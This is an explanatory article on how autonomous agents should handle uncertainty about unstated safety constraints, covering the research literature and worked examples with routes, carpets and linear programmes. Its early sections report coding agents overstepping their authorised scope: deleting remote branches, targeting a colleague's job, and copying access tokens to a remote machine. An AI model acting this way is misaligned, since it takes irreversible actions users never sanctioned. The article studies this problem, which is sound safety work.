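# Safety-constraint uncertainty: how an autonomous agent should act when it does not know which actions are forbidden

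## What does it mean for an agent not to know which actions are forbidden?

An autonomous agent faces safety-constraint uncertainty when it knows the goal a person has given it but does not know everything the person would find unacceptable in pursuing it. An agent here is any machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a household robot or a language model that runs commands on someone's computer. Safety constraints are limits that the agent may not break, no matter how much doing so would improve its result on the task.

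Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case, adapted from an AI company's internal incident log, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and remote branches on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match them, and issued a delete command. Auto mode, which launched in March 2026 according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode* (2026), automatically checks commands like this one before they run. Anthropic gives three reasons for blocking the deletion: the request was vague, nobody could undo the action, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

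No instruction ruled out the remote branches, and the agent was working on its assigned task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats the risk as a problem of authorisation, not capability, because an agent can finish the job and still do damage by taking reasonable-looking steps that the user never sanctioned. The authorised scope is the set of actions a person has permitted, in words or by clear implication, and any other action is an out-of-scope action. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) distinguishes overeagerness, where a model is trying to do what the user wants, from sabotage, where it works towards its own ends. Lim and Neo note that developers' published reports on their 2026 models still describe overeager behaviour. One OpenAI model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job that the user had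 only asked it to keep alive.

### Why people leave limits unstated

Fuller instructions would help, but people seldom give them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the source of most of the vocabulary below, explains that users lack the time, patience or foresight to go through everything, and may wrongly assume that the agent has common sense. In the paper's example, a housekeeping robot leaves doors open behind it because this gets the floors clean sooner. The owner never mentioned the doors or that the cat gets out through them.

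Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that there are far more things an agent should not do than things it should do, and that people forget most of the former because their surroundings already satisfy those preferences. When a vase is standing unbroken on its table, nobody thinks to say that it should stay that way. Shah and colleagues connect this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI, which is that a description of an action has to cover everything the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

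Everyday requests leave some prohibitions unstated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example "Delete old documents to free up space", which tacitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. An agent that takes this literally and tries to free as much space as it can will start with the largest old files, which may be irreplaceable.

Lawyers and economists had long known of the same problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The terms look complete, but neither party means them to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons for such gaps. The parties may not think of a circumstance, or working out and drafting a clause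 for it may cost more than it is worth. Some terms are hard to describe unambiguously, or depend on things a court could not check. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. Most of these reasons carry over to instructions for machines, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a mismatch between the specified reward and what people value is routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. (They are less sure about the strategic reasons, such as hiding private information from the other side, since a designer does not bargain with a machine.) If they are right, better drafting can reduce the number of unstated limits but cannot eliminate them.

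### Three kinds of ignorance

What would close one gap may do nothing for another, so it helps to sort them by what is missing.

Sometimes a person has a settled view about what is forbidden but has not stated it. For example, someone may know that they do not want wet shoes on a pale carpet but not have mentioned it. This is an unstated limit, and the agent can learn it by asking one question.

Sometimes the rule is clear, and the agent may even know it, but the agent lacks a fact it needs to apply the rule. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot meets boxes that might contain something fragile, and the user knows what is in each box but the robot does not. Anthropic calls this sort of error an honest mistake and treats it separately from overeagerness. For example, the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. In another case from the log,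 a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job on the computing cluster with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An agent doesn't need to be told that deleting a colleague's job is wrong, but this one needed to know whose job it was, which it could have found out by looking or by asking.

Then there are cases that neither the agent nor the person has thought of. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept going, smearing the mess around the house. Presumably the designers had never considered whether the robot was allowed to do that. This is the worst of the three kinds of case, because the agent cannot ask about something missing from its model of the world, and the person has no answer ready.

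There is little formal work on this last kind. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) study a decision maker who realises that there are actions she does not know about and explores to find them, like a first-time video-game player who thinks that her only moves are the arrow keys. They do not consider unknown states a major problem and focus on unknown actions. For an agent under constraints, unknown states probably matter more. The Florida robot had all the actions it needed, but its model of the floor lacked an entry, which its owners discovered only afterwards.

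Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. The user who wanted old branches deleted may have had a firm view about the remote ones, or may have forgotten they existed. The agent may also not have known who owned them.

### States, policies, value and features

Planning researchers describe an agent's situation with a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of choices made one after another. It has a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, a table of probabilities for which state follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state, and a reward, a number that scores each action in each state. It also has a starting state $s_0$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for which action to take in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect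 from following it:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness. When $\gamma = 1$, the formula adds up the rewards without discounting.

Zhang and colleagues use a factored MDP, which describes each state as a list of features, such as where the robot is, whether a door is open, and whether the carpet is clean. Twenty features with two settings each make more than a million states. A person couldn't go through them all to mark the bad ones, but could conceivably go through twenty features.

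A side effect is a change to a feature that is not part of the goal. Many side effects are harmless, and some are unavoidable, such as the battery charge a robot uses to cross a room. But if the reward depends only on the task, every other feature has zero weight, and even an agent that is neither clumsy nor hostile will break something valuable to finish a moment sooner.

### A robot, a switch and a carpet

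Zhang and colleagues consider a robot that must turn off a switch in a small building as quickly as is safely possible. The quickest path crosses a carpet and dirties it. The robot could instead go through door d1, which is already open, push box b1 or box b2 out of the way, and open door d2 to reach the switch. It could also take longer to walk around all the boxes and open only d2. None of these paths touches a third box, b3, or a third door, d3, elsewhere in the building.

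Zhang and colleagues rank the four paths without assigning them numbers. To calculate their rewards, suppose that the robot loses one point per minute, that $\gamma = 1$, and that it also has a long path that disturbs nothing. All the paths end with the switch off, so the reward for that doesn't affect the comparison.

| Route | What it changes besides the robot's position and the switch | Value |
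|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | −2 |
| Past box b1 | b1, d2 | −5 |
| Past box b2 | b2, d2 | −6 |
| Around the boxes | d2 | −8 |
| Long detour | nothing | −10 |

This world is deterministic, so choosing a policy means choosing a route. A robot that considered only value would cross the carpet. The detour is eight points worse, which is the most the robot can lose here by not knowing what is forbidden, provided it keeps to the detour until it learns more.

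### Free, locked and unknown features

The robot sorts the features into three groups. Free features are the ones it knows it may change, namely its own position and the switch, because the goal implies both. Locked features are the ones it knows it must not change, such as a vase the owner told it to keep away from. Unknown features are all the others, which in this building are the carpet, the boxes and the doors.

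The person sorts features into only two groups, free and locked. In slides on the same work, Zhang and colleagues define a negative side effect as a change to a feature that the person has locked, whether or not the robot knew. In this literature, a safe policy is therefore one that reaches the goal while changing only features known to be free. The definition ignores severity, so a dirty carpet counts as a violation just as a broken heirloom does.

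Four unknown features matter to the routes in the table (the carpet, b1, b2 and d2). The person could consider each one free or locked, which gives 16 possible combinations, and the robot does not know which is the true one. If the carpet is free, the best permitted route is worth −2. If the carpet and d2 are both locked, the best permitted route is worth −10 whether or not the boxes are free, because both box routes also open the door. Zhang and colleagues have their robot treat unknown features as locked until told otherwise, so it takes the detour.

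The scheme depends on the assumption that the robot's knowledge may be incomplete but contains no errors. Every feature the robot believes to be free is free in the user's view, and every feature it believes to be locked is locked. In symbols, with $A$ for the agent (the robot) and $U$ for the user, $\Phi^A_F \subseteq \Phi^U_F$ and $\Phi^A_L \subseteq \Phi^U_L$, where $\Phi_F$ and $\Phi_L$ are the sets of free and locked features.

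With language-model agents this is the assumption to worry about, because an agent can be careful about every feature it has classed as unknown and still do harm through one it has wrongly classed as free. The agent in the branch case does not seem to have hesitated over whether the remote branches were unknown; it acted as if the phrase "old branches" had made them free. Anthropic found a similar error in the automatic check meant to catch such actions. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but then treated something the user had said as consent, though the user's words did not cover the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the project's recorded history.

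The two-way division on the person's side is also a simplification. It fits an unstated limit exactly. It can also handle a missing fact if the person knows what is in the box and can answer the robot's question about it, since the robot in this model cannot look inside. It does not fit an unforeseen matter, because it assumes that the list includes every feature and that the person has already decided about each one. Permissions can also have conditions. Zhang and colleagues mention interior doors that may stay open only while the outer doors are shut, and boxes that the robot may move only a short distance, but they mostly set such cases aside.

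### Where the problem came from

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes an early version of the problem. It imagines a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. The paper proposes a constraint called *dont-disturb*, which overrides direct orders. If the agent can free the space only by deleting protected files, it should refuse. This covers how an agent should obey a limit that has already been written down, but the paper leaves writing the limits to the user. It also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about its starting point.

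*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) drew attention to the difficulty of writing down every constraint. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A designer can penalise the robot for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls, and penalising each in advance may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer should have asked for something closer to the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Most of the remedies they discuss discourage the agent from changing or influencing things in general. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test environment with a pushable box, and described the limits on a task as implicit safety constraints.

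At the University of Michigan, Zhang, Durfee and Singh let the agent ask the person questions instead. Their 2017 work was about which question a robot should ask when it is unsure of its reward function. Their 2018 paper moved the uncertainty to side effects, in a building where the robot already has a safe route and is looking for a better one. Their 2020 paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, uses the same building, with its switch, carpet and boxes, but the robot no longer starts with a known safe route, because every way to the switch changes something it may not be allowed to change. It has a probability that each unknown feature is free to change. The person's answers may show that no safe route exists, and then the robot has to stop and report that it cannot do the job.

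## How does not knowing a limit differ from not knowing what the person wants?

In Zhang and colleagues' building example, the robot takes a long detour because it treats the carpet as off limits until someone tells it otherwise. A robot could instead assume that the owner places some unknown value on a clean carpet, estimate that value, and weigh it against the time saved by crossing. Both robots lack the same information about the owner, but the second will sometimes cross the carpet knowing that the owner may object.

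### Rewards average out and limits do not

A theorem supports the second robot. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) infer a person's reward function from the person's behaviour. Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function, so their method gives each candidate a probability. They proved that an agent with this uncertainty should follow the policy that is best for the average of the candidates, weighted by probability.

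The proof is short. List the reward of every state in a vector $R$, and let $T^{\pi}$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The values of the states are then

$$V^{\pi} = (I - \gamma T^{\pi})^{-1} R$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix in front of $R$ depends on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the rewards. So the value from the starting state is a weighted sum of rewards, $w_{\pi} \cdot R$, in which each weight measures how much (discounted) time the policy spends in a state. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

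$$\mathbb{E}[w_{\pi} \cdot R] = w_{\pi} \cdot \mathbb{E}[R]$$

An agent with very uncertain beliefs about the reward therefore acts as if it were sure the reward equals the mean of those beliefs. This holds only if the agent has to settle on a policy now and will learn nothing more. If it can ask a question first, the spread of its beliefs matters, because different answers may call for different policies.

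In the switch and carpet example, suppose the owner has locked door d2, leaving the carpet route, worth −2, and the long detour, worth −10. Let $q$ be the probability that the carpet matters to the owner. If the uncertainty is about reward, and dirtying a carpet that matters loses 20 points, then crossing is worth $-2 - 20q$ on average. The robot crosses when that exceeds −10, which means when $q$ is below 0.4. At $q = 0.3$ crossing is worth −8, so the robot crosses despite a 30% chance that the owner will be upset.

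If the robot does not know whether the owner forbids crossing, it has nothing to average, because crossing is either forbidden or allowed, and saving eight minutes does not excuse a violation. The robot can instead keep the probability of a violation low. A chance constraint requires that probability to stay at or below a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 (how to choose that number is a separate problem), a robot that must commit to one route crosses only when $q$, the probability that crossing is forbidden, is at most 0.05.

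The two robots differ more when the alternative gets worse. Suppose the detour takes 1000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

| Chance that the carpet matters | Reward agent, detour −10 | Constrained agent, detour −10 | Reward agent, detour −1000 | Constrained agent, detour −1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | crosses | crosses | crosses | crosses |
| 0.3 | crosses | detours | crosses | detours |
| 0.6 | detours | detours | crosses | detours |

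The reward agent now crosses regardless of its beliefs, because its score would fall only to −22 even if damage were certain. The constrained agent behaves as before. Many owners would find a 17-hour detour ridiculous, and we discuss below whether that shows something wrong with constraints.

### Why a penalty that works in one task fails in the next

The reward agent's choices follow a simple rule. It crosses when

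$$q < \frac{\text{minutes saved}}{\text{penalty}}$$

so the penalty of 20 gives it a tolerance of 8/20, or 0.4, in the first building. A designer who wanted a tolerance of 0.05 could get it by raising the penalty to 160, and from outside nobody could then tell the two robots apart. But put the same robot in the building with the 1000-minute detour, and 998/160 is more than 6, so it crosses even if it is certain that the carpet matters. That building needs a penalty of 19,960. If the designer keeps this figure for the first building, the robot there crosses only when $q$ is below about 0.0004, and it will go the long way round when it is 99.9 per cent sure that nobody cares. No single penalty gives the right tolerance in both buildings, because the penalty fixes a rate of exchange and the tolerance then depends on how much there is to gain.

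In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of some cost at or below a threshold. The Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, is the penalty per unit of cost at which the constrained solution is also optimal for the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost. Engineers training neural networks often use the same device, adding a requirement to the training objective with a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Position* that this method is sound for convex problems (roughly, those without separate valleys in which a search can get stuck) if the engineer already knows the right multiplier. Engineers rarely do, and a weight that works for one network may fail on another. In one example, searching for the weight that would leave half of a network's parameters at zero took seven full training runs, while a method that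 enforced the requirement directly took one.

Even the right multiplier may not keep the robot within the limit. Suppose the robot may choose its route at random and $q$ is 0.3. It can then cross one time in six and keep the overall chance of a violation at exactly 0.05. The multiplier for this problem is 8/0.3, or about 26.7, and with that penalty crossing is worth −10, the same as the detour. Crossing one time in six is therefore among the penalised robot's best policies, but so is crossing every time, which raises the chance of a violation to 0.3, six times the limit.

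The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains this flaw in general terms. An ordinary MDP always has a non-random best policy, but in some constrained MDPs every best policy is random, so a combined reward cannot single those policies out. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If your opponent plays at random, every strategy breaks even on average, so knowing the opponent's strategy gives you no reason to play at random yourself, even though you should if the opponent can adapt.

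### Why reward learning cannot guarantee safety

An agent that watches a careful person at work and infers a reward function that explains what the person does can still fail to learn the limits along with the goals, however well the inference goes. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*.

The counterexample has one state and two actions, and each action may be chosen at most half the time on average. The only policy that respects both limits is to choose each action with probability one half, so a careful demonstrator does that. An inference method looks for a reward function under which this behaviour is optimal. Any such function must score the two actions equally, since otherwise the demonstrator would do better by always taking the higher-scoring one. But if the scores are equal, always taking the first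 action is also optimal, and that policy breaks a limit. Every reward function the method could return therefore has unsafe optimal policies.

Lindner and colleagues extend the example to two tasks. In the first, both actions earn the same known task reward. In the second, the second action earns one point more. The limits are the same in both tasks, so the even split is still the only safe policy. But the agent can't learn a single penalty that makes the even split optimal in both tasks when added to the task reward. The first task requires an equal penalty on both actions, while the second requires a penalty one point larger on the second action.

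The proof covers limits on how often or how much an agent may do something, and it depends on cases where the safe policy has to randomise. A flat ban, such as "never cross this carpet", doesn't require randomising, because removing the banned actions leaves an ordinary MDP, which has a best policy that needs no randomness. The difficulty with flat bans is the size of the penalty. A 20-point penalty protected the carpet in one building but not in the next. Lindner and colleagues suspect that penalty size also explains why, in their driving simulations, inferred penalties led to more violations when they were moved to a new task.

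### Which answers change the plan

The two kinds of agent also differ in what they gain from asking. Suppose $q$ is 0.3, the detour is worth −10, and the owner truthfully answers whether the robot may cross.

Without asking, the constrained agent would take the detour. The owner says "yes" with probability 0.7, and the agent then crosses and gains eight points. If the owner says "no", the agent takes the detour as planned and gains nothing from asking. The question is therefore worth 0.7 × 8, or 5.6 points. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the value of a question likewise counts only features that the agent has asked about and the owner has then declared changeable.

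The reward agent would cross without asking, so a "yes" doesn't change its plan. A "no", which has a probability of 0.3, makes it take the detour and score −10 instead of −22, so asking is worth 0.3 × 12, or 3.6 points. Once they have the answer, both agents act the same way and average −4.4, but they differ in what happens if they don't ask.

Which answer would change the reward agent's plan depends on what it already believes. Above $q = 0.4$ it plans to detour, so only a "yes" would change its plan. With more routes, either answer can. Suppose the robot can also clip the edge of the carpet, which takes five minutes and does 8 points of damage if the carpet matters. At $q = 0.5$ the straight crossing is worth −12, the detour −10 and the edge −9, so the reward agent clips the edge as a compromise. After a "yes" it would go straight across, and after a "no" it would detour. The constrained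 agent would not accept the compromise, because dirtying the carpet even slightly is still a violation.

This changes what happens when the agent decides not to ask. If the penalty for interrupting the owner is 4 points, the reward agent at $q = 0.3$ will not ask, because the answer is worth only 3.6 points to it, and three times in ten it will dirty a carpet that the owner cared about. The constrained agent will ask. If the penalty is 6 points, neither agent will ask, but the constrained agent will use eight more minutes of robot time and leave the carpet clean. An agent that treats unknown features as locked can be slower when it doesn't ask, but it will not do harm as a result, as long as it has classed the features correctly.

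### Inverse reward design

So far the robot has known that the carpet was in question. Cases that nobody thought of are harder, and the best-known attempt to handle them treats them as uncertainty about reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers write reward functions with particular situations in mind. It proposes that an agent should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of those situations, rather than as a definition of the goal.

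In one example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and writes a reward function that works well there. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward function gives it no sensible score, and a robot that optimizes the function literally may drive into it.

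The method has three steps. First, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward function the better the behaviour it produces in the training world, judged by what she really wants. If $\tilde{w}$ stands for the weights she wrote, $w^*$ for the weights she would endorse, $\tilde{M}$ for the training world and $\phi(\xi)$ for the features met along a path $\xi$, then

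$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

where the average runs over the paths that an agent following $\tilde{w}$ would take in $\tilde{M}$, and $\beta$ says how good a designer she is. Second, the agent turns this round with Bayes' rule to get a probability for each candidate $w^*$. This is the expensive step, because the agent has to compare $\tilde{w}$ with all the other reward functions she might have written, and each one means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling or by pretending that Alice had supplied a number of demonstrations instead. Third, the agent plans cautiously over the candidates that remain.

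The robot is uncertain about lava because the training world had none. Weights of −10, 0 and +10 on lava would all have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot can't tell from Alice's choice which she meant. It is sure about grass and dirt, where her tests constrained her choice.

The averaging theorem causes trouble at the third step. If the robot gives those three weights equal probability and maximises expected reward, the average weight on lava is 0, and it drives into the lava as readily as if it had never done the inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning in expectation discards the uncertainty they had worked to obtain, so they plan for the worst case instead. The robot samples candidate weights, scores each step of a path by the least favourable weight in the sample, and takes the path with the highest total. Lava now scores −10 and the robot goes round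 it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) also warn that planning on the mean or the most likely reward can produce overly aggressive and unsafe policies.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps and counted how often the robot touched lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. With the method, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor reading specifically for it. In a more realistic version, the robot had no lava reading and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. It still did well if Alice had defined her reward on those numbers, but much less well if she had first sorted the squares into grass, dirt and target, because the sorting could label a lava square as the target.

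Worst-case planning needs a baseline, because a score of −10 is bad only relative to something. If the robot uses its starting state as the baseline, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Using the typical features of the training world worked best in these tests, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the test maps being so similar to the training maps. Much of the robot's caution therefore depends on the choice of baseline, which the probabilities don't determine. Planners that treat unknown features as locked make a similar choice when they measure every change against the initial state. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, lists the same options of a worst case for each state, a worst case for each path, and a comparison with some baseline.

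Inverse reward design gives an agent a reason to be wary of things its designer never mentioned, which the division into free, locked and unknown features can't do unless the feature is already listed. But the robot avoids a giant pot of gold as firmly as it avoids lava, a problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect to solve by having the robot ask the designer. The agent can also learn only reward functions that its model can express. If it sees terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of the three captures what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test whether real designers make mistakes in the way the formula assumes. The method also gives lava a finite penalty rather than forbidding it, so if the worst weight in the sample is −10 and the way round loses 1000 in reward, the robot drives through the lava.

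### Is a limit just a very large cost?

Some people will say that this last outcome is correct in principle and only the number was wrong. On this view, every limit is just a penalty, and some penalties are very large. An owner who says "never cross the carpet" would not want the robot to spend 17 hours avoiding it, and certainly not to let the house burn down.

The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, supports this view. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a person's preferences over possible histories fit some reward function (with a discount that can vary from step to step) if and only if they satisfy five axioms. An absolute limit violates one of these axioms, continuity. Given a good outcome, a middling one and a terrible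 one, continuity requires that some gamble between the good and the terrible be exactly as attractive as the middling outcome for certain. Someone who treats the terrible outcome as strictly off limits accepts no such gamble, however good the odds. Since nearly every action carries some tiny chance of disaster, an agent that applied such a limit literally could do almost nothing.

A tolerance avoids the paralysis but breaks another axiom, independence. Suppose the tolerance is 5 per cent, and the agent prefers a fast plan with a 4 per cent chance of a violation to a slow plan with none. Then a coin toss is added. On heads the agent follows its chosen plan, and on tails it must do something else that carries a 10 per cent chance of a violation, whichever plan it chose. The overall chance is now 7 per cent with the fast plan and 5 per cent with the slow one, so the agent has to switch to the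 slow plan because of a branch that its choice doesn't affect. Defenders of costs can reasonably object to this.

An ordinary reward function, which scores each step without reference to what came before, generally cannot reproduce a limit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider the task of maximising one reward while keeping another at or above a threshold. They show that no single reward function ranks policies as this task does, except in degenerate cases: every policy meets the threshold, no policy can do more than just reach it, or the two rewards rank policies identically. They prove much the same for giving one reward strict priority over another. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a broad class of problems, including constrained MDPs, generally cannot be formulated with a reward that stays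 fixed over time.

These results are about ranking all policies. The case for treating limits as costs is stronger if only the top policy matters. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function can make any one policy optimal if that policy is fixed and not random, and Zhang and colleagues mention heavy penalties as one way to encode their locked features. But an agent in a complicated world seldom finds the best policy, so the rest of the ranking matters too. Suppose the owner has definitely locked the carpet, the penalty for crossing it is 20, and there is also a clumsy safe route that takes 30 minutes. The detour ranks first at −10, as it should, but the carpet ranks second at −22, ahead of the clumsy route at −30, so a robot whose planner misses the detour will cross the carpet.

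Reward functions can also express a task in each of several environments when no single reward function expresses it in all of them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which asks when a reward function can make a chosen set of policies optimal and all others worse. Sometimes none can, even in one environment. In a grid, for example, no reward on positions singles out the four policies "always go north", "always go south" and so on, because a reward that made all four optimal would make mixtures of them optimal too. When such a function exists for a known environment, their algorithm finds it efficiently. Bowling and colleagues think that defining goals as sets or rankings of behaviour sometimes leads to unsatisfying conclusions, and they define goals by preferences over histories instead. Their criticism is fair for goals, but a limit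 on an agent is often a limit on its behaviour.

Some limits require an agent to remain able to do something, whether or not it ever does it. Skalse and Abate give the example of always being able to return to the starting state. Ordinary reward functions typically cannot express this kind of limit either. Someone who tells a coding agent to do nothing that cannot be undone is asking for something very similar.

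Even if the owner's preferences satisfy all five axioms, so that there is a correct penalty for dirtying the carpet, the robot does not know what it is. Designers usually don't either, and Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper on how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". A robot that maximises expected reward will act on its average guess at the penalty, and the larger the reward it is pursuing, the less its uncertainty affects what it does. Ramirez and colleagues add that stated limits help with accountability, because others can check them and relaxing one is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties work better for soft preferences.

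Treating a limit as a penalty to weigh against other goals may well match what people would choose in the end and still be a poor way to build the agent. With a fixed limit, the person decides when an exception is worth making. A robot that takes a 17-hour detour to avoid crossing the carpet is probably making a mistake, but the owner can correct it with a single "yes". A robot that sets the penalty too low crosses without asking, and the owner finds out only after the carpet is damaged.

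## What should the agent assume about an action nobody has mentioned?

A robot that treats a limit as fixed must still decide what to do about a carpet nobody has mentioned. It could assume that everything unmentioned is off limits, accept a small chance of being wrong, or try to change as little as possible. Suppose for now that it cannot ask anyone, so its assumption determines what it does.

### The strict rule as a linear programme

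Zhang and colleagues have their robot treat every unknown feature as locked. They find its best plan with a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums. Standard software can solve these problems exactly.

A policy's value is not a weighted sum of the probabilities that make up the policy, so the programme works with occupancy measures instead. The occupancy $x(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent can expect to be in state $s$ and take action $a$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. The value of a policy is then each occupancy times its reward, added up, and the programme is

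$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, T(s' \mid s,a) + \mathbb{1}[s' = s_0] \quad \text{for every state } s'$$

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every } s \text{ where a locked or unknown feature has changed}$$

The first constraint, flow conservation, requires the visits to each state to equal the discounted visits arriving from other states, plus one if it is the starting state. This ensures that an agent could achieve the occupancies. The second constraint encodes the safety rule. Once the solver has the occupancies, the policy in each state is to take each action with probability equal to its share of that state's occupancy.

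The safety constraint applies only to states, but it rules out actions too. Stepping onto the carpet leads to a state with a dirty carpet, which must have zero occupancy, so by flow conservation the robot can never take that step. The same reasoning excludes an action with one chance in a million of dirtying the carpet, since it would give the forbidden state positive occupancy. This does no harm in the building, which has no randomness, but in a world with accidents it may exclude nearly every action. Zhang and colleagues (2020) remark that a designer could put an upper bound on the occupancy of unsafe states instead of setting it to zero.

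The programme also does not distinguish the robot's changes from other people's, because it only compares each state with the initial one. If the owner might open door d3 while the robot is working, every plan that lasts long enough includes a state where an unknown feature has changed, so the robot has no permitted plan even if it never goes near d3.

### What the strict rule costs

In the building with the long detour, the strict rule makes the robot spend ten minutes on a two-minute job. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a plan like this may itself surprise the user, who expected the errand to be quick.

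In the 2020 paper's building example, the robot knows no safe route at the start, so the solution to the programme as written is to stand still, which is safe but useless. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the occupancy of the goal states to reach some minimum. The programme then has no solution when no safe route exists, so the robot can tell that it must get more permissions or give up.

The programme also requires more computation as problems grow, because it has a variable for every state-action pair and each extra binary feature doubles the number of states. Approximate methods can handle larger problems, but Zhang and colleagues warn that they may not guarantee safety or optimality.

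For an agent on a computer, I suspect that the list of free features would be the biggest practical problem.

Editing a file also changes its timestamp, the available disk space and perhaps a log, and if nobody has classed those features as free to change, the agent cannot edit anything. Somebody therefore has to list many harmless changes in advance.

### Three softer rules

A robot that will accept some risk needs to know how likely each limit is. Suppose it believes the owner has locked the carpet with probability 0.30, box b1 with probability 0.04, box b2 with probability 0.02 and door d2 with probability 0.01, all independently. Let $L$ be the set of features the owner has actually locked, and $\Phi(\pi)$ the set of unknown features that policy $\pi$ changes.

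A chance constraint limits the probability of any violation:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\Phi(\pi) \cap L \neq \emptyset\big) \le \delta$$

When the features are independent, the probability that a route is safe is the product of the probabilities that each feature it changes is free. Zhang and colleagues also use this calculation to find the route most likely to be safe. The route past b1 changes b1 and d2, so its probability of being safe is 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.950, and its risk is just under 5%.

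A limit on expected cost gives each violation a cost $c$ and caps the average total:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

This is the constrained MDP again. It is easy to solve because the expected cost is a weighted sum of occupancies and adds only one row to the linear programme. It can also reflect severity. If moving a locked box has a cost of 2 and any other violation has a cost of 1, the route past b1 has an expected cost of 0.04 × 2 + 0.01 = 0.09, and the route past b2 has an expected cost of 0.05.

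The worst-case rule does not average at all. It takes a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of constraint sets that the agent still finds plausible and requires the plan to respect every one of them:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(\pi) \cap L = \emptyset \;\text{ for every } L \in \mathcal{C}$$

If $\mathcal{C}$ contains every possible set, this is the strict rule. Suppose instead that it contains only the sets with a probability of at least 1%. Five sets qualify: nothing locked, the carpet alone, b1 alone, b2 alone, and the carpet with b1. None of them includes d2, so the robot may open that door.

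| Rule | Route chosen | Value | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint, at most 0.05 | Past box b1 | −5 | 4.96% |
| Expected cost, at most 0.06 | Past box b2 | −6 | 2.98% |
| Worst case, sets of at least 1% | Around the boxes | −8 | 1% |
| Strict rule | Long detour | −10 | 0 |

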